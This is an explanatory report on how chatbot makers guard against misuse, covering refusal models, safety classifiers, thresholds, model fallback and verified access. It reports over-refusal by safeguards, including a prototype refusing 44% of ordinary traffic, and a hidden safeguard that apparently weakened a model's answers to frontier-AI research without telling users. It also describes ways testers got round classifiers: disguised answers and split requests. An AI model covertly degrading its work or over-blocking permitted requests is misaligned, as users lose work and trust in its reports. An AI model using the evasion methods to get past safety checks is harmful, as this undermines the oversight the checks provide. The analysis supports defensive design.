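Chai uses a tailored model for a much narrower job. When Chai's classifiers flag a message as an attempt to generate child sexual abuse material or a sign that the user intends self-harm, this model answers in place of the companion. The company told eSafety that it had trained the model specifically to tell the user that the message was inappropriate.

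The need to stay in character pushes the companion to play along with the user, but the refusal model has no character to maintain. Chai can also retrain the companion without weakening the refusals, and a model with one job is easier to test than one that must handle any conversation. However, the refusal model only answers messages that the classifiers flag. When they miss one, the user is still talking to a model tuned for entertainment.

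The two kinds of flagged message also need different replies. A firm refusal is right for someone who wants abuse material, but it could harm someone who has just admitted to thoughts of self-harm. Chai told eSafety that in self-harm cases the model offered resources and tried to calm the situation. Yet eSafety's findings list Chai among the companies that did not direct users to support when they detected self-harm. Chai's web page *Urgent Help and Support Services* now describes a notification that refers such users to crisis services. eSafety did not test the companies' claims, so it is unclear what a distressed Chai user saw in 2025.

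### The Ash audit

There is much better public evidence on Ash than on either companion, though it comes largely from Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, which employs four of the audit's six authors. Stamatis and colleagues examined test questions as well as 20,000 real conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December, all from users who had agreed to the use of their data. A language model checked each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

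It flagged 800 conversations, 456 of which Ash's safety classifier had already caught. Clinical psychologists reviewed the rest and confirmed a risk in 80. In 77 of these, the answering model had given the user crisis resources without being prompted by the classifier. In one conversation, a user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and later used only the symbols. The answering model interpreted the symbols correctly, although the classifier missed them.

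All three failures involved self-harm, not suicide. Stamatis and colleagues express them as 0.015% of all conversations, or 0.38% of the flagged ones. A better measure of the answering model is 3 in 80, or 3.75%, because those 80 were the confirmed cases in which it was the only safeguard left. Even that rate may be too low, because the psychologists saw only conversations that the reading model had flagged, in at least one reading for September and at least three of four for December.

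The audit also counted a conversation as handled once crisis resources appeared, whatever else Ash wrote. It did not measure whether Ash improved anyone's mental health. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026), an essay by a former head of the US National Institute of Mental Health, says there is little evidence that such chatbots are effective.

Stamatis and colleagues compared Ash's answering model, without its classifier, with three general-purpose models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They asked 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated how risky a direct answer to each question would be. The table shows the share of answers that addressed the question directly, as judged by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

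| Clinicians' risk rating | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.17% | 0% | 13.67% | 0.17% |
| High | 0% | 33.6% | 78.8% | 56.2% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 61.9% | 68.7% | 66.1% |
| Low | 26.6% | 89.0% | 93.0% | 92.4% |
| Very low | 5.25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ash was clearly more careful with high-risk questions, but it also avoided nearly all the very-low-risk ones, which asked about statistics and public policy. GPT-5's share of direct answers fell steadily from 100% to 0% as the risk rose, while Ash was more direct with medium-risk questions than with the safest. Stamatis and colleagues write that Ash adjusts its directness to the risk more appropriately than the general models, but their own results seem to contradict this. An indirect answer can still be useful, for example if it gives a helpline number, but it doesn't help a student who needs a statistic.

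A second test counted harmful answers to 30 requests about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Ash gave harmful answers 6.2% of the time, GPT-5 20.3%, GPT-5.2 42.7% and GPT-5.1 52.0%. The abstract reports only the GPT-5.2 figures from this test, although GPT-5 came much closer to Ash. The significance tests for GPT-5.2 also don't match the percentages printed beside them, so the comparisons with GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are safer to rely on.

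Ash's lead shrank when the testers followed up with an innocent-sounding reason for the request. On self-harm and suicide, its rate of harmful answers rose from 0.4% to 10%, close to GPT-5's 13%. On two other sets of requests, one plainly unsafe and the other designed to get around safeguards, every model gave safe answers at least 98.9% of the time. Ash was therefore safer mainly on questions where the user's intention was unclear.

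A system prompt might give a general model some of that advantage. The general models had none in these two tests, so the results don't show how much safer a page of instructions about suicide risk would have made them. Ash's caution suits an app that people open because they are in distress, but the pharmacy chain also has to serve the parent with the paracetamol question, and a model tuned like Ash might well avoid answering it.

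## Smaller models that check messages and answers

The pharmacy chain can make its answering model less cautious than Ash, so that it talks plainly about doses, and use a separate safety classifier to detect misuse. A classifier is usually smaller and cheaper than the model it guards, and the chain can retrain or replace it without changing how the chatbot answers.

### From a written policy to a decision

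Developers start with a written policy that lists what to flag and what to let through. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this policy a constitution. Its example for chemical weapons restricts advice on acquiring and purifying certain chemicals, but permits explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications. The pharmacy's policy might restrict advice on getting codeine without a prescription, but permit questions about its side effects.

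The developers then need labelled examples, which people can write by hand. Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026) did this in *AlbanianLLMSafety* for Albanian, a language with almost no safety data. Their 2,951 prompts cover 11 categories of harm, each with a one-line criterion. Because every prompt belongs to a category of harm, developers can use the collection to find harmful prompts that a classifier misses, but not harmless ones that it wrongly blocks.

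Writing examples by hand is slow, so Anthropic has a language model generate most of them. The model, which has not been trained to refuse requests, writes requests and answers for every permitted and restricted category. Software then translates and rewords them, and adds the kinds of disguise attackers use. Anthropic also mixes in ordinary harmless messages collected from contractors.

Harmless messages that look harmful need special attention. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report on a classifier from the company Astroware AI, describes pairing every kind of harmful example with a harmless one that has the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. For example, "How do I get codeine without a prescription?" might be paired with "Why does codeine need a prescription?" Without such pairs, a classifier may learn to flag the word "codeine".

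Some training labels are wrong, especially in public datasets. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a small open classifier trained on about 54 million examples. Its developers had a second model check the labels and discarded the examples on which it disagreed. This removes mistakes, but it could also remove difficult examples that the second model got wrong.

After training, the classifier gives each text a score between 0 and 1. Shieldstral takes a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?", together with the text to check. The model assigns a number to each possible next word, and the score *s* compares the numbers for "yes" and "no":

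*s* = exp(*z*_yes) / (exp(*z*_yes) + exp(*z*_no))

A common way to train a classifier is to give each example a label *y*, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce this penalty:

−[*y* log *s* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)]

The penalty is small when the score is close to the label and very large when the classifier is confidently wrong.

A threshold turns the score into a decision. Shieldstral's is 0.5, but a deployer can choose another. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) points out that neural networks tend to be overconfident, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of harm. The sensible way to set the threshold is to test it on real messages. Sharma's team first set limits on over-blocking, including a maximum increase of 0.5 percentage points in false positives on a sample of multi-turn chats. It then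 chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits.

Besides blocking or recording the message, a flag can trigger a fallback, as happens with some biology requests to Claude Fable 5.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose the chain replaces its input check with a better classifier that catches 95% of harmful messages and flags only 0.5% of harmless ones. Of the 1,000 harmful messages that arrive each day, it flags 950 and misses 50. It also flags 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 16% of its 5,945 daily flags are correct.

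In general, if a share *p* of messages is harmful, and the classifier flags a share *t* of the harmful messages and a share *f* of the harmless ones, the proportion of flags that are right is:

*tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

At the pharmacy *p* is 0.001, so the false positive rate matters much more than the catch rate. Even if a classifier caught every harmful message, only 17% of its flags would be correct. Halving the false positive rate would raise that to 28%. At one minute per flag, staff would spend about 100 hours a day reviewing the original classifier's flags.

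Developers usually test classifiers on collections with a much larger share of harmful messages, which makes flags look more reliable. If half the messages were harmful, more than 99% of this classifier's flags would be right. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the smaller version of HaloGuard missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones, averaged over seven public tests. At those rates, it would flag nearly 43,000 harmless pharmacy messages a day and catch 905 harmful ones. The actual number of false flags would probably be lower, because some of the tests include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, while most of the pharmacy's customers ask about things like opening hours.

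### Moving the threshold

Akinrele and Gowda measured the trade-off between missed attacks and false positives for several detectors of prompt injection. The table gives their results for one detector, a small language model called RoBERTa. The familiar messages came from the same collections as RoBERTa's training examples, and the unfamiliar ones from other collections. The last column applies each false positive rate to the pharmacy.

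| Harmless messages flagged | Attacks caught, familiar messages | Attacks caught, unfamiliar messages | Harmless pharmacy messages flagged per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55.1% | 43.6% | 9,990 |
| 5% | 95.7% | 58.3% | 49,950 |
| 10% | 98.5% | 63.0% | 99,900 |

Accepting a false positive rate of 5% instead of 1% looks worthwhile for familiar messages, but much less so for unfamiliar ones. If the pharmacy's harmful messages resembled the unfamiliar attacks, going from 1% to 10% would catch about 194 more of them a day but also flag nearly 90,000 more harmless messages, or over 460 for each additional harmful message caught.

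The familiar figures are rough because each test set contained only 40 harmless messages, so a 1% limit allowed no false positives. Akinrele and Gowda also determined the catch rates after scoring each set, whereas a deployer has to fix its threshold beforehand. A new kind of harmless message can then push false positives well above the planned rate. LLM Guard, a ready-made scanner, performed fairly well on a standard set of attacks, but on a set whose harmless messages contained attack-like wording, it caught no attacks at the 1% limit.

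### Before, during and after the answer

A classifier can read the customer's message, the finished answer, or the answer as the model writes it. It can also use the answering model's internal states, which are the numbers the model computes to produce each word.

| What the classifier reads | Delay for the customer | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| The message | A short wait before the answer starts | One extra check, but a block saves the cost of answering |
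| The finished answer | A wait until the whole answer is ready | One extra check, after the model has done its work |
| The answer as it grows | Little, because text can appear as the model writes it | Repeated checks, though the software can reuse earlier work |
| The model's internal states | Very little | Almost none, but the deployer needs access to the model |

An input check classifies a request without access to the model's response. Li and Zhan (2026) argue in *Safe Responses Matter* that this is the main cause of over-blocking. A well-trained model often answers a risky request well, with a refusal or a warning, but an input check that blocks the request prevents that answer.

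Li and Zhan's alternative, designed for models that handle images as well as text, uses the model's internal states to predict whether its answer will be harmful. They train a small classifier for each of the model's processing layers, keep those that do well on a validation set, and combine their predictions by vote. A request that the model refuses counts as safe, however harmful the request itself is. This makes sense when the model usually refuses when it should. A deployer that has weakened its model's refusals by fine-tuning has more reason to keep an input check as well.

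Most open classifiers that check answers wait for the complete text. *NExT-Guard* (2026) calls them post-hoc safeguards and lists Llama Guard 3 and 4 among them. These classifiers can judge the answer as a whole, but the customer sees nothing until they finish, which can be annoying when the answer is long.

A streaming check scores the answer repeatedly while the model writes it. Anthropic trains its version to predict from the beginning of an answer whether the whole will be harmful. The software stops the answer as soon as a score crosses the threshold, but the customer may already have read the harmless-looking start. In Anthropic's first large test, a software fault let people receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the check flagged an answer. One tester who seemed to have beaten the classifiers had actually benefited from this fault.

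### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on most questions in a field. With one, a non-expert could get a model's help with every step of, say, making a chemical weapon. Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the classifiers in 2025, and the headline figures for one don't apply to the other.

The first was a prototype with an input check and a streaming output check. Both checks were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded, so they weren't small. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to make the system answer ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a successful method. About 183 took an active part, and together they spent more than 3,000 hours on it, with a best estimate of 4,720. None of the 113 reports they submitted described a method that got all ten questions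 answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Few companies could sell a chatbot that refused so often, and its high refusal rate presumably explains some of its resistance to attack.

The second version used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku for both checks and covered chemical weapons only. Sharma's team tested it on 5,681 computer-generated attacks of kinds it had not seen in training. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. The team had kept only attacks that succeeded against a model without safety training, so the 86% is not an estimate of how often attacks on Claude work in general. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. They added 23.7% to the cost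 of running the model.

The team also rebuilt the prototype with its improved method under the original policy, which gives a fairly direct measure of how much over-blocking fell. False positives on Claude.ai dropped from about 44% of traffic to 1.74%. Attack success also fell when the team replayed a sample of the testers' messages, but those testers had been attacking the old system and might have found weaknesses in the new one if they had attacked it. The improvements included a much longer list of permitted content, new thresholds and more varied training examples. The team made these changes together, so the result doesn't show which helped most.

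### The 2026 successor

In later tests, Anthropic found a weakness in checking inputs and outputs separately. An attacker could get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless unless read alongside the question. Such disguises tend to make the model less capable. Anthropic measured this loss with two attacks that also split up the request and used disguises that did not depend on the question. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other. But in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) expected attackers to find methods that weaken the model less.

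Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It needed 50% more computing than the earlier pair of checks, so they looked for ways to use it less. The final system begins with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the answering model's internal states. Cunningham estimates that a probe needs less than a twenty-thousandth of the computing of even a small separate classifier.

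The probe checks all exchanges and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. A suspicious score from the probe leads only to this second check, so Anthropic can set the probe to flag fairly weak signs of trouble. The system also averages the probe's scores over neighbouring words, so that a single alarming word doesn't stop an answer.

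The table compares the four systems that Anthropic tested. A high-risk success is an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | High-risk successes | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
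| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses far less computing than the previous generation. If that generation added about as much to running costs as the 2025 version did, the final system adds less than 1%.

Cunningham's team compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the improvement is smaller against the team's own rebuilt version of the previous generation, which refused only 0.073%. The team measured the 0.05% on a month of real traffic in December 2025, while the classifiers ran in the background without blocking anything. The figure counts all flagged queries, including any that were harmful, so at most 0.05% of traffic was wrongly flagged.

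Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a method that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. The single high-risk success gives the system the lowest rate in the table, but one success is weak evidence for a ranking. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four successes on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues don't report attack success with and without the classifiers for the final system, so their effect can't be compared with the 2025 fall from 86% to under 5%.

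These figures all come from Anthropic and concern weapons of mass destruction. The pharmacy chain faces more ordinary misuse, and its policy has to cover much more borderline material.

### Open classifiers that a deployer can adapt

A deployer can download an open classifier and run it on its own computers, which keeps customers' messages in-house. Meta released the first widely used one, Llama Guard, in 2023. It classifies both messages and answers using a list of risks. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that the first three versions of Llama Guard were built on successive Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and also reads images.

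WildGuard also detects whether the chatbot refused, which helps a deployer find over-cautious answers. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, and one version checks answers as the chatbot generates them. Google's ShieldGemma comes in sizes up to 27 billion parameters.

Several classifiers from 2026 are much smaller. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes one with only 0.3 billion parameters. It labels the message, the answer and the type of harm in a single step, instead of writing its verdict word by word. The paper reports accuracy close to that of models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, with delays up to 17 times shorter. HaloGuard has versions with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters but checks only incoming messages. Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters, and a deployer can change its policy by rewriting the yes-or-no question it answers.

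Llama Guard's users can replace its list of risks without retraining the model, as Zaghouani and colleagues note, but this may not be enough. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested such a replacement on posts from the social network Bluesky. With Bluesky's rules, Llama Guard 4 blocked fewer harmless posts than with its own list, but it still did worse overall than the general model Meta built it from. Training on one fixed list seems to have made it less able to follow another. Shieldstral caught most of the violations but flagged too many acceptable posts.

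Social media posts differ from messages to a chatbot, so these results may not carry over to a pharmacy. Still, they suggest that the chain should try a plain general-purpose model with its policy in the prompt before assuming a specialised classifier will do better.

### A check on the chatbot's job

Some harmless requests have nothing to do with a chatbot's job, as when someone asked the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot for a computer program. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Uber built for such requests. It compares each message, and then each answer, with a written list of what that chatbot is for.

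Uber's engineers considered four designs:

- The first turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the most similar examples of allowed and blocked messages. It is the fastest, but every chatbot needs its own up-to-date collection of examples, and unfamiliar requests confuse it.
- The second gives a general language model the written list and asks it to allow or block the message.
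- The third uses the stored examples for clear cases and the language model for the rest. It is accurate, but Uber would have had to maintain both systems.
- The fourth is a model fine-tuned on allowed and blocked examples. It worked well for chatbots in its training data and less well for new ones, or when a chatbot's job changed.

They chose the second design mainly because one model can serve many chatbots, and they can update it by editing the list instead of retraining it. Their comparison rates accuracy with labels such as "medium" and "high", not measured scores, so it is hard to tell how much the designs differed. The argument is also stronger for Uber than for a company with one chatbot. A fine-tuned classifier could suit the pharmacy chain well if its chatbot keeps the same job for years.

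The chosen model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, which keeps it fast. In a load test, the median check took between 19 and 25 milliseconds and 90% of checks finished within about 61 milliseconds, not counting delays elsewhere in the system.

Uber picked this model even though it let through 15% of a general set of attacks, compared with 7% to 12% for the smaller models Uber tried. The smaller models blocked far too many real customers. One approved only about half to two-thirds of legitimate requests, whereas the chosen model approved at least 99%.

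To measure the whole system, Pal's team built a test of 2,180 messages for four imaginary assistants for office work, Slack, banking and travel. The first row of the table gives the model's results with only a general description of the assistant. The other rows give its results after the team added lists of allowed or blocked uses. The table excludes messages that mixed a proper request with an improper one.

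| What the model received | Accuracy | Off-topic requests caught | Should-block items let through | Legitimate items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description | 85.7% | 57.3% | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| List of allowed uses | 93.2% | 83.3% | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| Same list, after revision | 95.9% | 93.5% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| List of blocked uses only | 71.2% | 14.5% | 49.0% | 8.7% |
| Revised list plus blocked uses | 94.9% | 96.8% | 2.0% | 8.2% |

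The list of blocked uses did badly because nobody can write down everything a travel assistant shouldn't do. It caught 87% of deliberate attacks but very few sensible requests meant for some other assistant. Adding it to the list of allowed uses caught slightly more than that list alone, but blocked more than twice as many customers.

The test favours the lists of allowed uses, though. Pal's team labelled the messages according to the same lists that the check then enforced, so a model without a list had to guess which messages the team would allow. They also revised the list after studying the mistakes it led to, although they ran a further test on held-out messages. They report that, in real use at Uber, the system blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate interactions and allows fewer than 2% of those it should stop. These figures are based partly on human review of cases where a stronger model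 disagreed with the check.

At the pharmacy, this kind of check would probably let the parent's paracetamol question through, because questions about doses are part of the chatbot's job. It would be less useful against a conversation that goes wrong gradually, as Kumma's did, because it checks each message without the earlier ones. Pal and colleagues plan to include earlier messages in a later version.

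## Sending different requests and users to different models

If a pharmacy chain's chatbot uses a safety check that can only pass or block messages, it will refuse every customer the check wrongly flags. With models of different capability, the chain could instead send suspicious questions to a less capable model, or give trusted users access to a more capable one.

A company that sends different requests or users to different models needs a signal to sort them by and a rule for acting on it. It also has to decide what each group gets and how much to tell users about the sorting. The table compares three examples. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two versions of one Anthropic model, released together in June 2026. ChatGPT for Teens is the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI gives to users it believes are 13 to 17.

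| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | ChatGPT for Teens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts by | Request | User | User |
| Signal | A classifier's reading of the conversation | The applicant's identity and work | Stated age, or age predicted from use |
| Decision | Software switches models after a flag | Anthropic approves or rejects the customer | Software applies the teen settings |
| What the user gets | An answer from a less capable model | The same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards | ChatGPT with extra limits and parental controls |
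| What the user is told | A notice, and a label on the answer | Customers have to ask for access | Introductory screens about the teen version |

### Why a switch can be better than a refusal

A weaker answer usually costs a legitimate user less than no answer, so a company that uses fallback can afford to act on fainter signs of trouble. Suppose a request has probability *p* of being harmful. Let *H* be the expected harm if the more capable model answers a harmful request, *h* the harm if the fallback model answers it, and *q* the loss to a legitimate user who gets the weaker answer. Switching models reduces the expected loss when:

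*p*(*H* − *h*) > (1 − *p*)*q*

If *H* is 1,000, *h* is 100 and *q* is 1 (all invented numbers), switching is worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 0.11%. Refusing instead would prevent all the harm, but a wrongly refused user might lose 10, so refusal would be worthwhile only when *p* is above about 1%.

If the fallback model would do as much harm as the first one, *H* − *h* is zero and switching only makes the answer worse.

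### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic judged that its new model could seriously help people planning cyberattacks or dangerous biological research, so the public version, Fable 5, came with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answered it.

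According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries, because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but no longer trusted that to be enough.

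In Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation then stays on Opus until the user changes it back. Changing back may not help, because the flagged message is still in the conversation and can set off the classifier again. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flag pauses the conversation instead. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that somebody else wrote can also trigger a flag.

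Most of the evidence that the classifiers catch determined attackers comes from Anthropic, which reported that participants in an outside bounty programme for the cyber classifiers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief first test.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on LessWrong, defends the broad launch by arguing that users would otherwise have had Opus for every request. This argument is good when applied to a programmer whose requests rarely fall back to Opus, but much weaker for a biologist who got Opus for nearly all of her work anyway.

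### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard against work on frontier LLMs, the most advanced language models. Anthropic disclosed in the system card, its technical report on the model, that these interventions would "not be visible to the user", according to Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power*. WinBuzzer reported that Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

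Researchers were furious. Dean W. Ball, a research fellow who writes about AI policy, called the practice "shockingly hostile" and warned that it could damage people's work, including his own, without their knowing. For example, someone comparing models might record a deliberately weakened answer as the best Fable 5 could do. Few requests were affected, but they came mostly from people whose work depended on knowing what the model could do.

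Anthropic backed down within two days. It apologised for making "the wrong trade-off" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would give developers a reason. It had introduced the safeguard partly to keep foreign adversaries from overtaking the United States in advanced chips and language models, according to Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model*.

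Press accounts of the dispute contain some mistakes. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that the model's documentation did not disclose the restriction, but the system card did. WinBuzzer described the safeguard as a defence against distillation, which Anthropic treated separately. Several outlets wrote that Fable 5 had secretly passed requests to a weaker model, but it more likely weakened its own answers. The 11 June changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists a new description of the safeguard as a fallback to Opus. Anthropic also removed a word that had marked it as different in kind from the other safeguards.

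Secrecy is reasonable in one respect, because notices let an attacker see exactly when the classifier has fired and keep rewording the request until no notice appears. Anthropic warned that visible safeguards might be easier to get round and might produce more false positives while it tuned them. But secrecy also keeps users from reporting false positives that look like ordinary bad answers, and Anthropic relies on such reports to improve its classifiers.

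On 12 June Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic later restored both models.

### One question about lab results

A woman using Fable 5 in the Claude app on launch day pastes in her blood test and asks whether her iron is low. The classifier for biology questions very probably flags hers, because it covers nearly the whole subject, and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus can most likely explain an iron result well, so the answer loses little. But if she then asks for help with a spreadsheet in the same conversation, Opus answers that too unless she notices and switches back to Fable 5.

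Anthropic spent several weeks that summer rewriting the classifier's policy to describe harmless uses in more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the draft. Anthropic then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use ones, which could serve good or bad ends. In early August the company deployed the new version and said users should see far fewer fallbacks on subjects including lab results.

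If the woman asks the same question after the update, Fable 5 will probably answer it without showing a notice or switching models. Questions about toxicology or the design of new molecules still go to a fallback model, which by then is the newer Opus 5. Some harmless questions near those subjects do too, because Anthropic keeps a safety margin around them.

A mistaken flag may also cost the customer money. At launch, Anthropic did not charge for input when a classifier blocked a request before any answer appeared. By September it charged for such blocks in biology, distillation and frontier LLM development, to disrupt coordinated attacks. If the classifier wrongly flags a biology question, a customer who pays by use can therefore pay for both the blocked request and the Opus answer.

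### What Anthropic's percentages measure

Anthropic's published figures for Fable 5 measure different things, though news reports and users often treat them as competing estimates of how often the classifiers are wrong.

| Figure | What it counts | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5% | Sessions with any fallback, on any subject, in early data from June 2026 | How many of the fallbacks were mistakes |
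| About 85% | The fall in biology fallbacks after the August update, in Anthropic's own testing | How common they were before or after |
| About 0.03% | Traffic that Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard to affect | Anything about the other classifiers |

None of these figures is a false positive rate. The 5% includes requests that Anthropic meant to reroute. The 5% is also an average over sessions, which may each contain many messages, so the share of messages rerouted was probably lower. The rate would have been far higher for a pharmacist or biologist.

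The 85% reduction in biology fallbacks doesn't show what share of the remaining ones are mistakes. If 10 of every 100 fallbacks had been correct and the new classifier still catches all 10, then 5 of the remaining 15 are mistakes. If only 2 had been correct and it still catches both, 13 of the 15 are mistakes. In either case, most of the reduction presumably helps harmless users, provided that Anthropic's check for missed harmful requests was good.

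Later statements allow only rough comparisons. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than its predecessor, Fable 5, did at launch, but that its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. In September the company said its false positive rates were lowest in biology, distillation and frontier LLM development. Cybersecurity is the only category missing from that list, and Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates there even though Fable can help with routine security work.

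### Fallback in another company's product

Fable 5 would have been a poor fit for the pharmacy chain's chatbot in June. Nearly every customer asks about medicines, so the chain might have paid for Fable 5 but mostly received Opus 4.8.

Automatic fallback to a second model works in Anthropic's apps, but a deployer that uses the API has to set it up. Otherwise a flagged message gets a refusal. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn developers in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that every request needs the setting. A "try again" button often builds its own request, so a customer who uses it to resend a flagged message gets a refusal if the programmer forgot the setting there. Fallback can also fail when the second model is overloaded.

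The deployer also decides what its customers learn about the switch. If the classifier blocks a request before any text appears, the customer sees only Opus's answer. The deployer can check which model answered in the usage record that comes with the response, but it doesn't have to show this to customers. So the fallback is visible to developers and users of Anthropic's own apps, as Anthropic promised in June, but not necessarily to anyone else.

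### When the lower tier is less safe

Anthropic's fallback depends on Opus being less able to help with a weapon. A deployer that writes its own fallback code could choose an older model to save money, and older models may have weaker safeguards. For instance, according to Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5, Opus 4.6 had no classifiers that blocked cyber requests. A flagged request could then reach a model that is less capable but much more willing to help.

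A less capable model is no safer for a distressed user, because the danger comes from careless or misjudged answers, and a weaker model may well give more of them. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and OpenAI said that this made them follow safety guidelines more consistently.

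They are also slower. A month later OpenAI began sending distressed users to an updated version of GPT-5 Instant instead, a faster model that it had trained to recognise distress better. OpenAI has since replaced both models, and it is unclear whether ChatGPT still switches models for distressed users.

### Verified access

A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack might send the same question about growing a virus, and no classifier could distinguish them by that question alone. Anthropic's example of the overlap between beneficial and dangerous research is captopril, a blood-pressure drug scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom.

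Verified access uses information about the user to decide which model they get. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards, and at launch Anthropic offered it only to approved customers in Project Glasswing, its programme for companies that defend computer systems and run critical infrastructure. Anthropic planned a separate programme that would give biologists the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards, so an approved laboratory would get only the dangerous capabilities its work requires.

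Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified organisations access to the company's most capable models for their own research, with looser safeguards on biology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a similar programme for security teams. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, to a small group of testers.

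Approval is a strong signal, but it is slow and crude. A student or independent researcher with good reasons for access may have no organisation to vouch for her, so she keeps getting the weaker answers. Once an organisation has access, so does a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen password. At that point, Anthropic relies mainly on monitoring. At launch, it required all traffic on models of this class to be stored for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

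Verification can also be a matter of degree. Anthropic considers "account trust signals" when it refines its safeguards on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so two customers who ask the same question may be treated differently. It doesn't explain what the signals are where it mentions them, which makes it hard for a customer to contest a wrong judgment.

### Sorting users by age

Very few teenagers will apply to a chatbot company for stricter safeguards, so companies have to place users in age tiers without an application. Most companies, including Character.AI with its teen model, start by asking for a date of birth, but a child can lie about it.

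Since January 2026, OpenAI has used a model to try to identify users under 18 from signals such as how old the account is, when the person uses it and what they talk about. In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, Vaishnavi J (2025) welcomed the company's 2025 promise to apply its under-18 safeguards when it was unsure of a user's age. She also asked how accurate the predictions need to be when the mistake is to treat a 13-year-old as an adult.

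ChatGPT's mistakes about age are easier to correct when it classifies an adult as a teenager than when it classifies a teenager as an adult. The adult will notice the restrictions and can remove them by proving his age to an outside verification service, while the teenager has little reason to complain.

These systems have very little information about users who aren't logged in. Nield reports in *I Analyzed the Seven Biggest AI Chatbots* that OpenAI applies its under-18 limits to these users by default, while Google's Gemini gives them only the protections that all users have. OpenAI's choice is safer for children, and adults can avoid the limits by logging in.

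### Tests of ChatGPT for Teens

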